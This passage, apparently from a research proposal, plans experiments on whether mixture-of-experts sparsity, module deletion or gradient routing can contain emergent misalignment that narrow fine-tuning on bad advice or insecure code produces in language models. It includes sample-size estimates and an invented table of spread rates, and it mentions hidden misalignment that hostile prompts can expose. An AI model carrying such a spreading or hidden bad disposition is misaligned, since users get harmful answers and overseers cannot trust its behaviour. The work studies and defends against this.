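$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers from each model. The value 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the power) of detecting a real difference. For 1% and 2%, this gives $7.85 \times (0.0099 + 0.0196)/0.0001 \approx 2{,}300$ answers per model. The Nemotron test had 1,200 per checkpoint.

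The formula assumes a perfect judge. Schreiber and Goldstein had two language models score the same 100 completions and found only moderate agreement (0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). If a judge catches 70% of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, true rates of 1% and 2% would be measured as 1.69% and 2.38%, and the required sample size would rise to about 6,600.

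It also assumes that the answers are independent, but a hundred answers to the same question tend to be similar. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.05, then 2,400 answers to 24 questions give only as much information as $2{,}400/(1 + 99 \times 0.05) \approx 400$ independent ones. Asking 2,300 different questions once each is better.

An experiment comparing architectures needs several training runs of each, because results vary between seeds and collecting more answers from one run doesn't reduce that variation. Schreiber and Goldstein published results for two seeds for eleven of their open models, and these imply a standard deviation between seeds of about 0.53 points on the ten-point alignment scale, though some of that is sampling noise. With that much variation, detecting a one-point difference between two architectures takes about six runs of each, and detecting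 a half-point difference takes about 19. Every run needs two fine-tuned copies, one trained on bad answers and one on good answers to the same requests.

### A worked table of spread

To calculate $R$, the ratio of off-domain to on-domain effect, an experimenter fine-tunes a separate copy of the model in each domain and tests every copy in all of them. In this invented table, each entry is the rise in misaligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the copy trained on good answers:

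| Trained on | Medicine | Finance | Law | Code | Off-domain average | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | **60** | 18 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Finance | 15 | **50** | 20 | 10 | 15 | 0.30 |
| Law | 12 | 24 | **60** | 9 | 15 | 0.25 |
| Code | 2 | 3 | 1 | **8** | 2 | 0.25 |

The average $R$ is 0.25, but the last row is too imprecise to count for much. The model learned little from the bad code, so an error of two points in the off-domain average could put $R$ anywhere between 0 and 0.5. The same error in the medicine row gives a range of 0.17 to 0.23. An experimenter should set a minimum on-domain rise in advance, perhaps 30 points, and leave out rows below it.

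Askin and colleagues built a grid of this kind from three domains (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). Each of the 12 cells has 4,100 training prompts and 400 test prompts. Misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task than to prompts in the same domain. A table organised only by domain can therefore mislead, because $R$ will be high if every test asks for advice and lower if the off-domain tests ask for summaries. For each cell, two others share its task, three share its domain and six share neither, so there should be a separate ratio for each of these three groups.

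A low $R$ also means little without a dense model for comparison, because some failures stay narrow without sparse routing. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on aligned data can make models *less* aligned in a related test domain. Misalignment rose mostly in the test domain that corresponded to the training domain. The main exception was the privacy test on Llama models. For example, safety training raised misalignment on that test to 13% in Llama-3.2-3B, a small dense model.

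### Experiment 1: vary the share of active experts

The first experiment trains a series of models on the same text, from fully dense to very sparse, and gives all of them the same narrow bad fine-tuning. The difficulty is that three quantities are tied together:

$$\text{active parameters} = \text{active share} \times \text{total parameters}$$

Lowering the share of a model's parameters that are active means changing the total number of parameters, the number of active parameters, or both. A single series of models therefore can't separate the effect of sparsity from the effect of size, so the experiment needs one series with total parameters fixed and another with active parameters fixed.

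If $R$ falls as the active share falls in both the fixed-total and fixed-active series, this is good evidence that sparsity contains the failure. If $R$ falls only in the fixed-total series, the cause could be the smaller amount of computation per token, and if it falls only in the fixed-active series, the cause could be the larger total number of parameters. If $R$ stays flat or rises in both, sparsity doesn't contain this failure. If $R$ is flat only in the fixed-active series, the result is harder to interpret, because the sparser models in that series are also bigger, and bigger models seem more prone to emergent misalignment.

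Whether a sparse model outperforms a dense one can depend on whether they are matched on active or total parameters. *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale* (Wael, 2026) compared an MoE model with 21 million parameters, about 15 million of them active, to dense models of both sizes. The MoE model's prediction error was 1.579 nats, which was lower than that of the dense model with equal active parameters (1.655) but higher than that of the one with equal total parameters (1.561). The order was the same on all three seeds.

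All the models need the same instruction and safety training before the bad fine-tuning, since a model can't lose aligned behavior it never had. The experimenter then saves checkpoints and compares models at equal success on the trained task. Matching task success isn't enough, because in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs the models had almost fully learned the task before misalignment appeared. Two models could therefore perform equally well on the task while one was a few steps short of becoming misaligned. The comparison should cover the whole curve of harm outside the trained domain against learning within it, and continue well after learning levels off.

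Another control divides the feed-forward layer into pieces but runs all of them on every token. Li, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) trained such models in *Slicing and Dicing* and found that performance got worse as the number of pieces grew. If such a model kept failures contained as well as a sparse one, the benefit would come from the division into pieces, not from sparse activation.

Several groups have already trained suitable models. For the fixed-total series, Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, released nearly 200 models with about 2 billion parameters and more than 50 with about 7 billion. Their MoE models use between 8.7% and 58% of their parameters at a time, and they also trained dense models for comparison. But the training text is private, and the sparser models were generally trained on more of it because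 the researchers equalised computation. In one set of runs they held the text constant, but this meant training the sparser models on it repeatedly, up to about eight times. Half of the active expert parameters in the chosen design also belong to an always-on expert, so even the sparsest models use many of the same parameters for every input.

*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) provides models for the fixed-active series. The models have 8 to 256 experts, with 2 to 16 active, and were trained on 125 billion tokens of public text. At the smallest width, those with 8 active experts use about 200 million expert parameters per token, while their total expert parameters range from 200 million with 8 experts to 6.4 billion with 256. Bad medical advice would suit these models better than insecure code, because less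 than 1% of their main training text is code and insecure code hardly affected small models in earlier tests.

Li, Rothermel and colleagues did more than 2,000 pretraining runs with active parameters matched to dense models, up to 6.6 billion parameters in total. They released their code and data, so another group could train more seeds. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) uses a smaller matched pair with five layers, and found that the MoE model had fewer but more specific features. This makes it more interesting to test how far a learned failure spreads in such a pair.

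Existing pairs of sparse and dense models are good enough for a pilot. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) compares the sparse Qwen3-30B-A3B with the dense Qwen3-32B, and the sparse Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with the dense Qwen3.5-27B. The largest activation in Qwen3-32B was 23 times that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the same learning rate may not suit both. OLMo-7B and OLMoE-1B-7B also come from a single laboratory, but *Deconstructing Pre-training* (2026) notes that the sparse model trained on twice as many tokens, with more code and mathematics.

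These rough estimates assume a data-centre GPU that costs \$2.50 an hour and performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. Training one of the 2-billion-parameter models took $9.1 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which is about 630 GPU-hours or \$1,600. Training ten new ones would cost at least \$16,000, and probably more because MoE training is less efficient. Fine-tuning released models instead would take 60 runs to cover five active shares, six seeds and two datasets. At four GPU-hours per run, including the tests, that would cost about \$600.

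Even with six fine-tuning seeds, there is only one pretraining run per architecture, and a quirk of that run could be mistaken for an effect of sparsity. Looking for a trend across dozens of separately pretrained models would reduce this problem, as would a version of the experiment small enough to pretrain each design several times. Wael's models each took about nine hours on a single consumer graphics card, so training three designs with three seeds each would take about three and a half days. Models this small can't give meaningful medical advice, but Askin and colleagues made an artificial dataset in which every task has two valid kinds of answer, one arbitrarily labelled misaligned. They trained a small GPT-2 model on it from scratch and could measure how far the "misaligned" kind spread.

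A further comparison would hold sparsity constant and vary modularity. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) released EMO, a modular MoE model, along with a standard MoE model that has the same architecture and was trained on the same trillion tokens. Keeping only a quarter of the experts lowered the standard model's performance by about 10 percentage points, compared with 1 for EMO. If EMO also has a lower $R$ after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the difference would be due to its experts' separate functions, since both models are equally sparse. If the two have the same $R$, then even well-organised experts don't confine a disposition. Six seeds would cost about \$240.

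### Experiment 2: train one part at a time

The second experiment tests which part of an MoE model a failure spreads through. The experimenter fine-tunes five copies of the same model on the same bad data. Fine-tuning updates all the weights in one copy. In each of the other four, it updates only one part: the experts used most on that data, an equal number of randomly chosen experts, the router, or the attention layers.

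The case for containment would be strongest if training only the selected experts taught the model the bad advice fully but gave a much lower $R$ than training everything. If training only attention also gave a high $R$, developers would have a practical rule, which is to freeze attention and fine-tune experts. If training only the selected experts gives an $R$ as high as training everything, the failure reaches other subjects through the experts themselves, and freezing attention won't contain it. If training random experts contains the failure as well as training the selected ones, the choice of experts doesn't matter, and the benefit comes from training fewer parameters.

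The number of trained parameters needs its own control, because training fewer parameters can make a general trait easier to pass on, as the subliminal-learning experiments with small adapters showed. Training only the router is the extreme case. *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2025) reports that the router accounts for about 0.03% of the parameters in a 7-billion-parameter MoE model, yet tuning only a few routers improved models. A fair comparison for the router version would train an equal number of randomly chosen attention weights.

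To find which part spreads the failure when all of them learn together, an experimenter can take the fully fine-tuned model and restore the original weights of some parts. Training each part alone doesn't show this. The experts, router and attention can each have their original or fine-tuned weights, which gives $2^3 = 8$ combinations without further training. If harm outside the fine-tuning domain disappears whenever attention is restored, but remains when only the experts or the router are restored, attention is necessary for the spread. If it disappears whenever the experts are restored, but remains when only attention is, that would point to the experts. A combination can also fail because its parts no longer work together, so each one needs a check that its answers are still coherent.

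This experiment could fine-tune Qwen3-30B-A3B on bad medical advice, which misaligned the model in earlier tests. *Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* includes fine-tuning of specific experts, so part of the design has a precedent. Five versions, six seeds and two datasets make 60 runs. At an hour each on eight GPUs, they would take 480 GPU-hours and cost about \$1,200.

### Experiment 3: delete a module that has learned a bad disposition

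The third experiment would apply gradient routing to emergent misalignment. The experimenter would add a removable module to a model, route labelled examples of bad advice to it, and mix in unlabelled ones. After training, the experimenter would delete the module and measure misalignment in every domain.

The share of the failure that remains is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{deleted}} - m_{\text{clean}}}{m_{\text{attached}} - m_{\text{clean}}}$$

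where each $m$ is a rate of misaligned answers and the clean model never trained on bad data. If the rate is 40% with the module attached, 4% after the deletion and 1% in the clean model, then $F = 3/39 \approx 0.08$.

Deleting any part of a network can change its behaviour, so the experimenter also deletes random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layers. If those deletions leave the rate of bad behaviour near 40%, the effect was specific to the module. If they bring it down to 10%, the behaviour was fragile, and the low $F$ is weaker evidence of containment. Salomone and colleagues used about ten random draws and describe the result as a noise band, not a calibrated probability. With 19 random deletions, deleting the module would beat all of them by luck only one time in 20. The module's deletion also has to pass a selectivity rule like the one Salomone and colleagues used,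 damaging ordinary abilities much less than it reduces the bad behaviour.

A second control trains the same extra neurons without routing. If deleting them works equally well, the result comes from the extra capacity rather than the routing. Varying the share of bad examples that are labeled, from 100% down to 10%, would test absorption. Experiments on sparse models should also compare a module that runs on every token with one that a router can skip. Absorption will probably work less well in the skippable module, making its $F$ higher.

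If none of 2,300 answers is misaligned, the true rate of misalignment could still be as high as about 0.13% (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of answers). Some of the questions should also come with a hostile system prompt or one that resembles the training data, since such prompts have exposed hidden misalignment before.

Qwen3-8B is a reasonable choice of model because the GRAFT experiments used it. Testing three levels of labelling, with and without routing, with six seeds takes 36 runs, and the clean models bring the total to 42. At four GPU-hours per run, the experiment would cost about \$420. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code data is public, and Askin and colleagues generated their prompts with a commercial language model, so another group could build a similar grid.

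### Experiment 4: keep training after the deletion

The fourth experiment tests whether the failure comes back when a developer trains the model further after removing a module, as developers usually will. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on aligned data from almost any cell of their grid reduced misalignment to near zero. Further training on good assistant conversations could therefore make a failed deletion look successful.

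The experimenter should further train four models: the one with its module deleted, one with a random deletion, one with the failure still in place, and a clean model. Each should be trained on three kinds of data, namely neutral text such as encyclopaedia articles, ordinary assistant conversations, and a small amount of bad advice on a subject absent from the original training. The clean model shows the effect of the further training by itself, since even harmless data can weaken refusals.

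On the first two kinds of data, the model with the deletion should behave like the clean one throughout if the failure was contained. On the third, the useful measure is how quickly the failure returns. Suppose it takes 1,000 bad examples to bring the clean model to a 10% rate of misaligned answers. If it takes 950 for the model with the deletion, the deletion removed nearly all of the disposition, but if it takes only 200, the deletion mostly hid the disposition instead of removing it.

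The training has to be long enough, since blocking features in Llama-3.1-8B worked for one pass through the data but failed after more passes. For larger models, the amount of further training should grow in proportion to the original training, which it did not in the GRAM experiments. The experimenter should also decide in advance which checkpoint will count, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

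Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 million tokens (as in the REX tests) takes about 8 GPU-hours. Testing four models on three kinds of data, with six seeds for each combination, would take 72 runs and cost about \$1,500. That cost is an upper estimate because the runs with bad advice would need far less data.

### Experiment 5: combine modules that passed alone

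The last experiment takes several modules that each passed the earlier tests and puts them in one model. Let $m_0$ be the rate of misaligned answers with no module, $m_1$ and $m_2$ the rates with one module each, and $m_{12}$ the rate with both. The interaction is

$$I = m_{12} - m_1 - m_2 + m_0$$

If the core model misbehaves 1% of the time, each module alone raises this to 2%, and both together raise it to 9%, then the interaction is $I = 9 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 6$ percentage points. Neither module would have caused concern by itself. If containment holds, the interaction should be near zero, both when the modules are attached and when the developer deletes one and keeps the other. The second case matters because one module may have learned to compensate for another.

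Interactions take more data to detect than simple differences because the estimate combines the errors in four measured rates. If three of the rates are 1% and the combined rate is 2%, detecting the interaction takes about 3,900 answers per version. Four modules form six pairs, and testing each pair at the 5% level gives about a 26% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 6,000 answers per version.

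Two controls would help explain a failure. One is a single module as large as the pair and trained on both datasets, which would show whether the problem comes from combining the modules or from the data. The other is a pair of modules trained together from the start. If that pair behaves well and the separately trained pair doesn't, the modules probably interfere because each was trained without the other.

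An experimenter could use the third experiment's method to make four modules for Qwen3-8B, one for each of four bad habits, and test all 16 combinations. With 6,000 answers per combination for each of six seeds, the test would require 576,000 answers, which would take perhaps 10 to 20 GPU-hours to generate. Scoring them with a judge model would cost more, about \$170 at 600 tokens per answer and \$0.50 per million tokens. The 24 training runs would add about \$240. With ten modules, the same test would require over six million answers per seed. A developer would instead have to test all the pairs and a random sample of the larger combinations, and could miss a failure that occurs only when three particular modules are combined.
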